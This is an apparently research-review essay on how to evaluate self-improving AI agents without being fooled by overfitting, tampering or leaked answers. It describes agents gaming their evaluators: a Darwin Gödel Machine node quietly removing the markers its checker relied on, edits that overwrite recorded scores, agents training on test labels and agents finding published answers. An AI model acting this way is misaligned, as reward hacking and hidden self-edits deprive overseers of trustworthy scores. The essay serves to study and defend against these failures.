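| Gene-Expr | classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | judge the sentiment of a text | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | classify images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | classify images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
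| HH-RLHF | predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | train a language model | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

Altogether, the reproducers matched 38 of 41 records. The explorers' scores on separate data that no agent could access also stayed close to their validation scores.

However, the standard for a match was lenient. A reproducer failed only if the explorer's result was more than 5% better in relative terms, which is about 4.5 percentage points for a model with 94% accuracy. On the census data, reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 79.2% and a full search reached 81.9%, a relative difference of only 3.4%, so an empty prompt would have passed. It would also have passed on SST-2. The gene data are a better test, because an empty prompt gave 61.8% and a full search reached 74.9%.

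The language-model experiment is more convincing. The explorer's best recipe had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. The compressor described it in prompts ranging from 64 tokens down to 4, and five reproducers worked from each. Performance held up at 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and two details of the model's design. So the reproducers did need information from the recipe, but 16 tokens were enough to carry it.

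Such a short message works only because the reader already knows a great deal about training language models. The refund agent's bundle instruction would probably pass a similar test. "For bundle returns, look up the single item's price first" takes about a dozen tokens, and a fresh agent given this line should gain about as much on the holdout as the candidate did. If the candidate had picked up forty special rules that happened to suit the holdout, a short summary would lose most of them. But with only 80 cases, even a short message doesn't prove that the strategy is general. Thirty-two tokens can hold about 530 bits, and recording whether to refund or refuse in every holdout case takes only 80.

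### One bit of feedback per attempt

In some runs, Bertran and colleagues also told the explorer only whether each new model beat the best one so far. On all eight datasets, its results on the untouched data were as good as or slightly better than those of explorers that saw the numerical scores. This supports the claim of Sun and colleagues that a proposer can make progress without holdout scores.

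The one-bit runs also have a usable error bound. A run ends after 50 attempts or seven improvements, and the first model always counts as an improvement. By the $j$th improvement, the other $j-1$ can have fallen among the remaining 49 attempts in $\binom{49}{j-1}$ ways. If the total error of 5% is divided equally among the seven improvements, the margin for the $j$th is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\binom{49}{j-1}\big/\tfrac{0.05}{7}\big)}{2n}}.$$

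With 5,000 cases, the first improvement has one possible history and the seventh has about 14 million:

$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 280}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.024, \qquad \varepsilon_7 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(280 \times 13{,}983{,}816)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.047.$$

The margin only doubles, from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of histories. With the shop's 80 cases, the same formula gives margins of 19 and 37 points.

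For accuracy scores well above 50%, a tighter version of the bound cuts the margin by up to half. On the five classification datasets, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the untouched data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margin.

These margins apply to the accuracy of each accepted model, not to its gain over the one before. The one-bit rule accepts any model that scores even slightly higher, so some accepted changes may be false promotions. Bertran and colleagues don't count how many are. Their bounds establish real progress only between models whose intervals don't overlap.

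### Longer searches

Fifty attempts is a short search for a self-improving agent. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran 72-hour searches on 30 Kaggle competitions. They trained models on 80% of the labelled data, used 10% to score candidates throughout the search, and kept the last 10% for choosing the final model. The agents saw their scores on the reused 10% but never its labels.

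If the search had badly overfitted the reused data, choosing the final model by its score on that data should have given a worse result than choosing it by its score on the unused data. The difference was small, and performance on Kaggle's own test data kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

They also reexamined earlier reports that agents get worse when they search for longer. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the average result was at the 56.8th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. With fixed, hidden evaluation data, it rose from the 71.8th to the 76.0th. They attribute the stagnation to lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, not memorised cases. The two setups differed in several ways, so the experiment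 can't isolate one cause, but it supports using an evaluator that the agent doesn't run.

A related measure is the loss from submitting an agent's model with the best validation score instead of the one that does best on the test. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured this over 24-hour runs in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. The loss was 1.9 percentile points when the agent worked in one long session and 6.8 when it took the best of many independent attempts. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the model that did best on the test was partly lucky.

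### Agents that can see the answers

All these results depend on keeping the hidden labels from the agent. Bertran and colleagues also ran explorers that could open the validation files, and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several tasks, they made overfitting easier still by shrinking the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10, for example) or adding wrong labels.

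The agents soon began training on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was better than their result on the untouched data by more than 10% in relative terms. This is label exposure rather than adaptive overfitting, because the agents had the answers.

In the reproducer test, Bertran and colleagues gave fresh agents a prompt of up to 128 tokens and raised an alarm if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. The test raised an alarm at all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and correctly raised none at 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

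Those figures would be different in a search where overfitting is rare. If 1 checkpoint in 100 were overfitted, the test would catch it but also raise about nine false alarms. The experiment also involved blatant cheating, which produced large gaps that are easy to find. It doesn't show that the test would detect a score that is two points too high, and a 5% threshold would usually miss one.

Information can also get past both restrictions if the model saw the validation data during its original training, as it may have, since several of the datasets are old and public. Bertran and colleagues reply that their explorers improved gradually and that very short prompts failed, both of which would be unlikely if the agent had memorised the answers. They acknowledge that datasets newer than the model would be a better check.

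### The final system or each accepted change

Researchers who think reuse does little harm mostly look at the final model, while Sun and colleagues want every promotion to be a real improvement, so both can be right about the same search. In Sun and colleagues' Covertype experiment, the best-of-eight method overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 reused cases, although almost a fifth of its promotions were false.

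A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $\hat V(A)$ be the holdout score of version $A$ and $e(A) = \hat V(A) - V(A)$ its error. The amount by which the holdout overstates the total gain from the first version $A_0$ to the last version $A_T$ is

$$\big[\hat V(A_T) - \hat V(A_0)\big] - \big[V(A_T) - V(A_0)\big] = e(A_T) - e(A_0).$$

The errors of the intermediate versions cancel out, so a long run of promotions can end with a fairly accurate total, provided the search hasn't pushed $e(A_T)$ far above zero.

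Whether a single promotion is false depends on how its true gain compares with the noise. Once a search has found the large improvements, many of the remaining candidates are almost exactly as good as the incumbent, and a rule that promotes any candidate with a higher score will often promote one that is slightly worse. Adding cases only partly helps, because the search can then accept smaller differences. When Sun and colleagues increased the holdout from 2,000 to 10,000 cases, the overstatement of the final gain fell by about two thirds, to 0.15 points, but the share of false promotions fell only from 19% to 17%, and 28 of the 30 runs still had at least one.

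Another of their experiments shows the same contrast. They gave REUSE a development set of only 500 cases and a low threshold for submitting candidates, then compared it with a version that promoted every submission without testing it on the holdout. REUSE made 47 promotions in ten runs, none of them false. The untested version made six false promotions, the worst of which caused a loss of 0.56 points, but the two versions' final results didn't differ significantly.

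A team that runs a search in private and releases only the final version needs to care only about the final gain. It can tolerate some useless changes along the way and save its fresh cases for one careful test at the end. Kaggle contestants and most of the research agents in these studies are in this position.

The refund shop is in a different position if every promoted version goes straight to customers. A loss of 0.89 points, the worst from a best-of-eight promotion, would mean about 89 more mistakes per 10,000 requests until a later version made up for it. A useless change can also do harm that the score doesn't measure, such as by making the agent slower or giving it a permission it doesn't need. And if the proposer uses the list of accepted changes to decide what to try next, false promotions will mislead it.

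Neither side's evidence supports relying on 80 cases. If a company has a holdout of several thousand cases, keeps the labels hidden and releases only the final version, I expect ordinary reuse to be good enough.

### An experiment on long-running agents

The main gap is that almost all the evidence comes from training classifiers and other models, where one run produces thousands of predictions. Sun and colleagues name coding agents as a natural next step. In a more decisive experiment, a coding agent would change its own prompts and tools over several hundred rounds. One group of runs would reuse a holdout and another would get new cases every round, with the same promotion rule for both. The Covertype experiment had no group with new cases, so it couldn't separate the effect of reuse from the effects of testing many candidates and picking the best.

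If false promotions were about equally common in both groups, adaptation to the reused cases would not be the main problem, and an ordinary correction for repeated testing would probably be enough. If they were more common with reuse, the case for strict limits would be much stronger, especially if the difference grew with more rounds or a more capable proposer. The runs should also vary the size of the holdout and whether the proposer sees full scores, a single bit or only promotion decisions.

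To detect false promotions, researchers would have to measure every promoted version on a large set of untouched cases. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports the difference between validation and test improvement for the version with the best validation score. A positive difference is a sign of overfitting, but measuring one version can't show whether earlier promotions in the run were false.

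Measuring every promotion would take many agent runs. If two versions differ on 10% of cases, it takes about 4,000 cases to reduce the standard error of their difference to half a point, which is barely enough to detect a one-point loss. Thirty runs with 13 promotions each, as in the best-of-eight results, would then require about 1.6 million agent runs for a single group. Pooling the promotions from late rounds to estimate their average effect would need far fewer cases per version, but it couldn't identify which promotions were false.

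## The case for keeping the evaluator out of the agent's control

Both sides of the dispute about reuse assume that each holdout score reflects how the agent performed on the cases. Suppose the refund shop's evaluator compares refund amounts using a function in the code of the version it is testing. A candidate behaves exactly like the incumbent and gets 56 of 80 holdout cases right, but its copy of the function has a tolerance of 500 instead of 0.05. If this turns 22 of its 24 failures into passes, the candidate has 22 wins and no losses. That would exceed even the 21 straight wins that REUSE requires in round 10 after two promotions.

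Researchers who worry most about an agent controlling its evaluator want to settle what the agent can access before addressing statistical questions. They think the agent must have no way to change the scorer, the tests, the promotion threshold or the records that the scorer reads.

### Places where a change can raise the score

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, sort such changes by the step of the improvement loop that they affect. In the refund shop, they could look like this:

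| Step | What happens there | Change that helps a useless candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | the evaluator loads and runs a version | retry each case until it passes |
| Evaluation | outcomes become scores | raise the tolerance to 500 |
| Selection | a rule promotes or rejects | lower the gain required for promotion |
| Recording | the system saves the results | write 100% over the real pass rate |
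| Propagation | saved results reach later rounds | leave failed cases out of the history |

In the paper's example, two lines in a long, mostly harmless edit set the recorded accuracy to 1.0 just before the program saves it.

This classification depends on what the code did before and after the change, not on the model's intentions. That is sensible because an agent can corrupt its score by accident. While tidying its code, the refund agent might make the refund tool return "accepted" after a timeout to avoid a crash. If the evaluator counts "accepted" as a completed refund, every timeout becomes a pass, and the promotion rule will keep the change because the score went up. A loop that makes enough edits will eventually make some that break the evaluator in the agent's favour, and the promotion rule will keep them even if the model never tries to cheat.

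Wang, Zhang and Shao also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audit the published runs of five self-improving systems. It flagged at least one problem in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, depending on the system, and in 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures are not rates of cheating, because the categories include incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, and because the auditor makes mistakes. In a test with planted examples, it wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate per edit, it would flag a clean change containing ten edits 48% of the time. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary ones may cause fewer false alarms. More tellingly, flagged changes often persisted among the best agent's ancestors, as one would expect if selection favours them.

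### The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool, especially when the context was very long. In one transcript it listed six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

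Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this problem and built a score for it. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. The checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned one point per task for avoiding this, and a second if every model call also used a tool. Its final score was the average over three programming tasks.

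Within 150 iterations, Node 96 scored 1.67 after its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool output from the text. Node 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, and recorded tool calls in another format. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker no longer had any markers to find. The code comment describing the edit, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like routine maintenance.

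The agent could not see the checking functions while it modified itself. Zhang and colleagues report that such hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no counts. Hiding the functions therefore seems to have helped, but the functions still relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, so node 114 could defeat them without modifying them.

The refund shop would make the same mistake if its evaluator relied on the agent's message that it had refunded 38.50. The evaluator should instead read the amount from the simulated payment service, which keeps its own record. Independent records would also help in judging node 96. Deleting invented output is an improvement if it stops the agent from acting on false results, but it would also remove any markers in that text, so the score would rise whether or not the agent had improved. A record kept by the sandbox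 would show whether the tests had run.

Zhang and colleagues kept some parts of the system out of the agent's control, including the archive of versions and the rule for choosing which one to modify next. They also suggest adding an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

### Why one lock is not enough

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two protections separately. Their agents edit a program that trains a model to predict credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of a text. The agent's workspace contains the training program, the evaluation script and the data, including the test answers. The four regimes differ in which script produces the official score and in whether the training program can read the test data. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 episodes per regime with each of two language models:

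| Regime | Official score comes from | Test data during training | Tampering succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | script in the workspace | readable | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | untouched copy outside | readable | 0% | 100% |
| Test data denied | script in the workspace | blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Fully locked | untouched copy outside | blocked | 0% | 0% |

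The attacks follow a fixed script, so the percentages show which attacks are possible, not how often an agent would try them. With the evaluator locked, the agent can still edit its own copy of the evaluation script, but the official score no longer depends on that copy. Locking doesn't help against a model trained on the test answers, because the unedited script will correctly report that model's very high accuracy. Blocking access to the test data prevents that training, but an agent that can still edit the script can make it report any accuracy.

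Atinafu and Cohen also ran two ordinary agents, which they asked only to improve the metric. Each language model completed 240 episodes per regime, 120 with each agent. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of all episodes and never tried to read the test data. In every regime where the evaluation script was editable, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, compared with none when the evaluator was locked.

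The published tampering rate is 0.5 with both language models, but it combines two agents, so it doesn't show that agents in general tamper half the time. The rate would be the same if one agent always edited the evaluation script and the other never did. If every episode had an independent 50% chance of tampering, the chance of exactly 120 tampering episodes out of 240 would be about 5% for one model and less than 1% for both. The 0.5 may be rounded, so this calculation isn't proof, but the rate could easily reflect one agent's prompt.

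The models were also very weak. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 has 7 billion, far fewer than the models that now run self-improving agents have. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been confusion. The logs showed no attempts to read the test data, but they could have missed files opened by a separate program that the agent had started.

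Results for stronger models vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks published in 2026, 13 leading models took illegitimate shortcuts at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (a DeepSeek model). These shortcuts included skipping checks as well as tampering with evaluation functions. NIST also cites the evaluator METR, which observed models modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. Even a low rate matters in a long search. If each candidate had a 1% chance of tampering, a run of 80 would have a 55% chance of including at least one that tried, and the promotion rule would favour that candidate.

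In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, locking the evaluator increased the ordinary agents' median running time by about 25% to 31%. Full locking added only about 2% for a control agent that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to additional checks and repeated evaluations. The slowdown would probably be smaller for the refund shop, because comparing 80 refund amounts takes almost no time next to running the agent on 80 requests.

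### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can get a misleading score without editing an existing scorer. Agents commonly write their own tests because people can't write a new specification after every change. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a language model could rewrite both the program and its tests. The researchers separately measured how well the final program played under conditions the model never saw, in which the game sometimes repeated the previous action.

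Across seven models and five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a program that chose its moves at random. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on the tests it wrote for all five games, yet its program for the submarine game Seaquest scored no points and its Pong program lost every point. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that got the minimum score of −21, which is a complete failure at the game but only slightly worse than the −20.7 of random play.

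A test score of 1.00 can be accurate but still mislead if the loop treats it as evidence of better play. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the tests may confirm that the paddle moves left when the program tells it to, without checking whether the program can win. In one run, the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while nearly all the agent's tests passed throughout.

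Guo and colleagues also give a bound that explains when such tests can't work. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of everything the agent can observe when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. A gate accepts the candidate when the evidence falls in some set $E$. Its probability of rejecting a good candidate is $\alpha = 1 - P_+(E)$, and its probability of accepting a worse one is $\beta = P_-(E)$. Therefore

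$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big[P_+(E) - P_-(E)\big] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

Suppose the refund agent's own tests pass 95% of the time when a candidate is good and 90% of the time when it is worse. If that result is the only evidence, the distance is the 0.05 difference between those pass rates, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting only the candidates that pass would reject 5% of the good ones and accept 90% of the worse ones. A stricter rule based on the same result could accept fewer of the worse candidates only by rejecting more of the good ones.

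The bound allows an agent's own tests to have low error rates if good and bad candidates produce clearly different results, because the distance is then large. The bound also applies to tests written by people, so an outside audit helps only if it distinguishes good candidates from bad ones better than the agent's tests do.

### Adding an outside audit

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, leaves the agent's tests in place for debugging but takes the final decision away from them. A fixed audit runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden game settings. If $b_t$ is the incumbent's audit score and $c_t$ the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

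$$c_t \ge b_t - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b_t|),$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a loss it tolerates. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. After a rejection, SEAL restores the previous program together with its previous tests.

This rule blocks large losses but doesn't require an improvement. If $\rho$ were 5%, ten accepted candidates in a row could each lose 5%, lowering the audit score by 40%. A shop that releases every promoted version to customers should therefore require a real gain, as the sign test does.

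On Breakout, Guo and colleagues ran each condition three times. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and the worst run:

| Model | No gate | Own tests decide | SEAL | Same audit, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
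| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL did better than no gate with all six models. Two other rules were meant to make the agent's own tests more reliable. One allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, and the other required the candidate to beat a trivial program. Each did worse than no gate with four of the six models. The first rule still lets an agent add many strict tests of the wrong thing, and under the second, a candidate can lose much of its skill and still beat the trivial program easily.

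In the last column, the agent also learned the audit scores. The agent's average was lower with five models and the same with one, which fits Sun and colleagues' argument for returning only decisions. But three runs per condition are too few to tell how large the effect is. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but its best and worst runs under SEAL were 52 points apart. For Gemini, MiniMax and Kimi, the differences between the two columns are small compared with the spread of the runs.

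The conditions in this table also allowed different numbers of attempts. In a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates, the average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the benefit came from the ability to reject a candidate and keep the old version, and the outside audit added only 1.5 points. Programs lost an average of 6.9 points between their best round and their last with no gate, compared with 0.5 when the agent's own tests decided and 0.4 with SEAL. These results weaken the claim that an agent's own tests can't protect it from losing skills, at least on Breakout.

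The audit can also be wrong, because keeping an evaluator out of the agent's control doesn't make its sample of cases representative. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, and the real score stayed at 13.8. The audit had prevented further losses, but it had also made a worse version the standard for later candidates.

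In 12 further comparisons in other games, SEAL had a better final score than no gate in nine, tied in two and lost one. The experiments are good evidence for using some acceptance test that the agent can't write, but how much such a test adds over simple rollback is uncertain.

### A build that protects the evaluator

*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI research agents whose evaluators run outside the agents' workspace. The agents can't access the test labels or the scoring files, and the system restores protected files before every validation. When candidates play games against an opponent, the system also builds a clean directory for each evaluation and keeps the opponent's random choices separate from the candidate. Otherwise a candidate could interfere with the random number generator and predict the opponent's moves.

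In the language-modelling task, the path to the validation data is blank inside the agents' sandbox, and the scorer opens the real file from outside. This has an advantage over a rule against opening the file, because an agent would find nothing at that path.

The refund shop could score a candidate along the same lines:

1. The evaluator makes a new directory from stored copies of the scorer, settings and fixtures, and checks that none of them has changed.
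2. It starts the candidate in a separate sandbox without access to that directory or the labels. The only outside connection leads to the language model.
3. It sends the candidate one customer message at a time. The four tools run outside the sandbox and keep their own records of each call.
4. When a case ends, the scorer reads the final refund and order from the tools' database and compares them with the label.
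5. The evaluator returns only the permitted result, such as a promotion decision for the holdout, and deletes the sandbox.

The separation in the second step must cover running code as well as files. If the scorer imports the candidate's code into its own process, that code can replace the comparison function at runtime without changing the scorer's files on disk. The candidate should therefore run as a separate process, under an account that cannot write to the evaluator's files.

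Someone also has to decide which version of the evaluator is approved. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which whoever writes a change can't also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a build file, but the system uses the file only after a person approves it. The approval is tied to a hash of the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels it. The shop could apply the same rule to its scorer, labels and promotion threshold.

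Controlling access to the evaluator doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting. MELD's private evaluator returns a score for each candidate, and the system uses those scores to train its agents. MELD then reports the best held-out score from the search, which probably overstates performance on new data somewhat. The shop therefore needs to keep the evaluator sealed and also limit what it reports.

Protecting a gate from edits can't make it infallible if candidates can predict its decisions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for any gate that is a computer program and always reaches a decision. A candidate could contain a copy of the gate, run it on itself, and then behave worse than the incumbent if the copy accepts and better if it rejects. The gate would be wrong either way. Reproducing the gate's decision is much harder without the hidden cases and labels, so the theorem is a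 reason to keep the evaluator's contents secret as well as protected from edits. Even with secrecy, though, a promoted agent can infer that it has passed once it meets real customers.

### Changing the evaluator legitimately

A protected evaluator can become outdated if the shop changes its return policy or the agent learns the weaknesses of a language model that grades its messages. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should improve along with the agents they judge. The paper's system lets agents rewrite AI reviewers, such as one that grades code, and uses those reviewers to guide the search.

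The reviewers don't change freely. The system divides the search into periods and freezes one reviewer for each. At the end of a period, it compares that reviewer with possible replacements on a fixed set of hidden examples with trusted labels. A replacement must score higher, and a tie keeps the old reviewer. If every measured score is within $\eta$ of the reviewer's true score $Q$, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta,$$

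so an unlucky replacement can be worse by at most $2\eta$. After a change, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer and rescores earlier agents when it needs them again. Mixing scores from two reviewers could favour an agent merely because the more lenient one had graded it.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the best agent from this search passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. All the pass rates reported for agents from the two searches are multiples of 1/28, so the test may contain only 28 tasks, in which case the gap is two tasks. In a second experiment, the acceptance rate for scientific papers written by agents rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. A panel of AI reviewers judged the papers, so this doesn't establish that human scientists would prefer them.

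Iacob and colleagues keep the scoring software and the labelled examples fixed. Their agents can change a reviewer only because a protected test decides whether to adopt the new version. They depart from the case for locking the evaluator mainly on how much of it must stay fixed. Some learned reviewer is hard to avoid for paper writing, which has no answer key. The refund shop has a written policy and correct amounts, so it would gain little from letting the agent develop its own grader.

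When the shop changes its policy, people should issue a new version of the evaluator and rescore the incumbent, as they would after correcting any case. Suppose the return period goes from 14 to 30 days, changing the correct outcome in 12 of the 80 holdout cases. The recorded policy lookup has to change too, or the agent will read "14 days" and be marked wrong for following it. Under the new version, the incumbent's score falls from 56 to 47, and a candidate scores 52. If the shop compared the candidate with the stored 56, it would reject a version that is 5 cases ahead on the current policy. If a change instead made high scores easier to get, the shop would make the opposite mistake and accept a useless candidate because it beat an old score.

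*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a check on the new evaluator. Developers score a set of frozen candidates with the old version, the new version and a protected reference, then look at which acceptance decisions have changed and whether independent outcomes support the changes. The shop could rerun its last ten candidates this way and have staff read the cases behind every reversed decision. If a reversal comes from the longer return period, the new evaluator is working as intended, but if it comes from an accidentally loosened tolerance, the new version has a fault.

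The agent can still report suspected errors in public cases, which is useful because real graders contain faults like the one that rejected 96.12. But a person should make the correction between rounds and never approve it together with a new candidate, because it would then be unclear which of the two had raised the score. That person should also read the code rather than rely on the agent's description, since node 114 described removing its markers as a format change.

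## Hidden answers and the case for cutting off the network

Even a scorer that the agent cannot alter will give full marks for a copied answer. If the agent finds "refund 38.50" somewhere instead of working it out, it passes the case, but that is no evidence that it can handle the next customer.

### Five routes to a label

Labels can reach an agent in at least five ways, and cutting off the network fully closes only one of them:

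| Route | Example at the refund shop | Does cutting off the network close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and version history | the order record already lists the refund that a clerk issued | no |
| Error messages and per-case results | a failed case returns "expected 38.50" | no |
| Memory from earlier runs | the agent keeps its notes on a hidden case | only if it keeps them on an outside service |
| Training data | the model's developer trained on a published copy of the cases | no |
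| The web | the agent finds a published copy during the run | yes |

Coding tests are especially likely to leak answers through version history. Developers often build a test case from an already fixed bug, and the fix may still be in the history of the repository given to the agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro to answers in the history. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying only the files as they stood before the fix. The refund shop should likewise supply each order as it stood when the customer wrote.

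Error messages can reveal hidden labels, which is easy to overlook because the messages are so useful for debugging. Software tests commonly print the expected value when they fail, and that value is the label. Even if the evaluator reports only whether a refund was too high or too low, the proposer can find the right amount among 10,000 possibilities within 14 attempts. If the label is either "refund" or "refuse", one run with case-by-case results reveals all 80 holdout labels, because whenever "refund" is wrong, the label must be "refuse". This is why the shop's evaluator never reports holdout results for individual cases.

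Leaks through memory are harder to prevent in a self-improving agent than in an ordinary one, because a self-improving agent is supposed to keep what it learns. Freezing the memory during the holdout run stops the agent from saving its own notes on the hidden cases. The shop also has to keep the logs of those cases away from the proposer, which normally reads logs to look for failures. If the agent updates its weights, the logs must stay out of the training data too, because a single case is hard to remove from a trained model.

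The underlying model may also have seen the cases before the shop used it. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an early sign of this problem. Among the easiest problems on a programming contest site, GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a split that clean would happen by chance about once in 185,000 times. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a more systematic check. It uses a search engine, limited to the years when the developer collected the training data, to see whether a test question and its correct answer appear word for word online. A match suggests that the item is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Evaluators can then score the model separately on clean and contaminated items. They have to guess the years if the developer doesn't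 disclose them.

Developers can be wrong about their own training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that, of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the model had been trained only on the public training set. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and it replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores on a "semi-private" set that it had not trained on. A team that builds its agent on someone else's model knows even less about the training data, so its safest hidden cases are ones that nobody had published when the model was trained.

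There are four reasons to cut an agent off from the network during a test. The agent can look up published answers, live pages change between runs, actions on those pages can harm real systems, and private cases can leak out.

### Answers that agents find while searching

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web to answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, three common tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the test's dataset, with the correct answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The agents often mentioned the discovery in their reasoning. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

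This has little effect on the overall score. Even if the 15% means percentage points, such a drop on 3% of the questions lowers the total by less than half a point. Han and colleagues accept that 3% may matter only on the hardest tests, where a one-point change can alter the ranking.

The same small leak can cause a self-improvement loop to promote an agent that hasn't improved. Suppose a research agent works through 1,000 questions, 30 of which have published answers, and the incumbent gets 12 of those 30 right by ordinary research. The proposer then produces a candidate that tends to search for the question itself, finds all 30 answers, and does exactly as well as the incumbent on everything else. The candidate has 18 wins and no losses, a result that two equally good agents would produce about once in 262,000 times. It would easily pass the first round of REUSE, which requires eight straight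 wins. Because the total gain is only 1.8 points, it looks like a normal improvement and would not trigger a check for suspiciously large jumps.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. A search may turn up web addresses that contain the test's name or the question's number, source material such as the article the question was based on, or the question together with its answer. Only a published answer clearly ruins the case. Finding the source article is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but in a test of research it is the whole task.

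BrowseComp tests research in this sense, since its answers are facts that are hard to find on the web, so an agent needs some version of the web to take it. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. For the model working as a single agent, the check found three cases that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the check found 11 cases. Anthropic added the pages that leaked answers to its block-list and ran those problems again. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

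Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check found nine more cases for the single agent, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. The team of agents solved 5 of its 11 flagged problems on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

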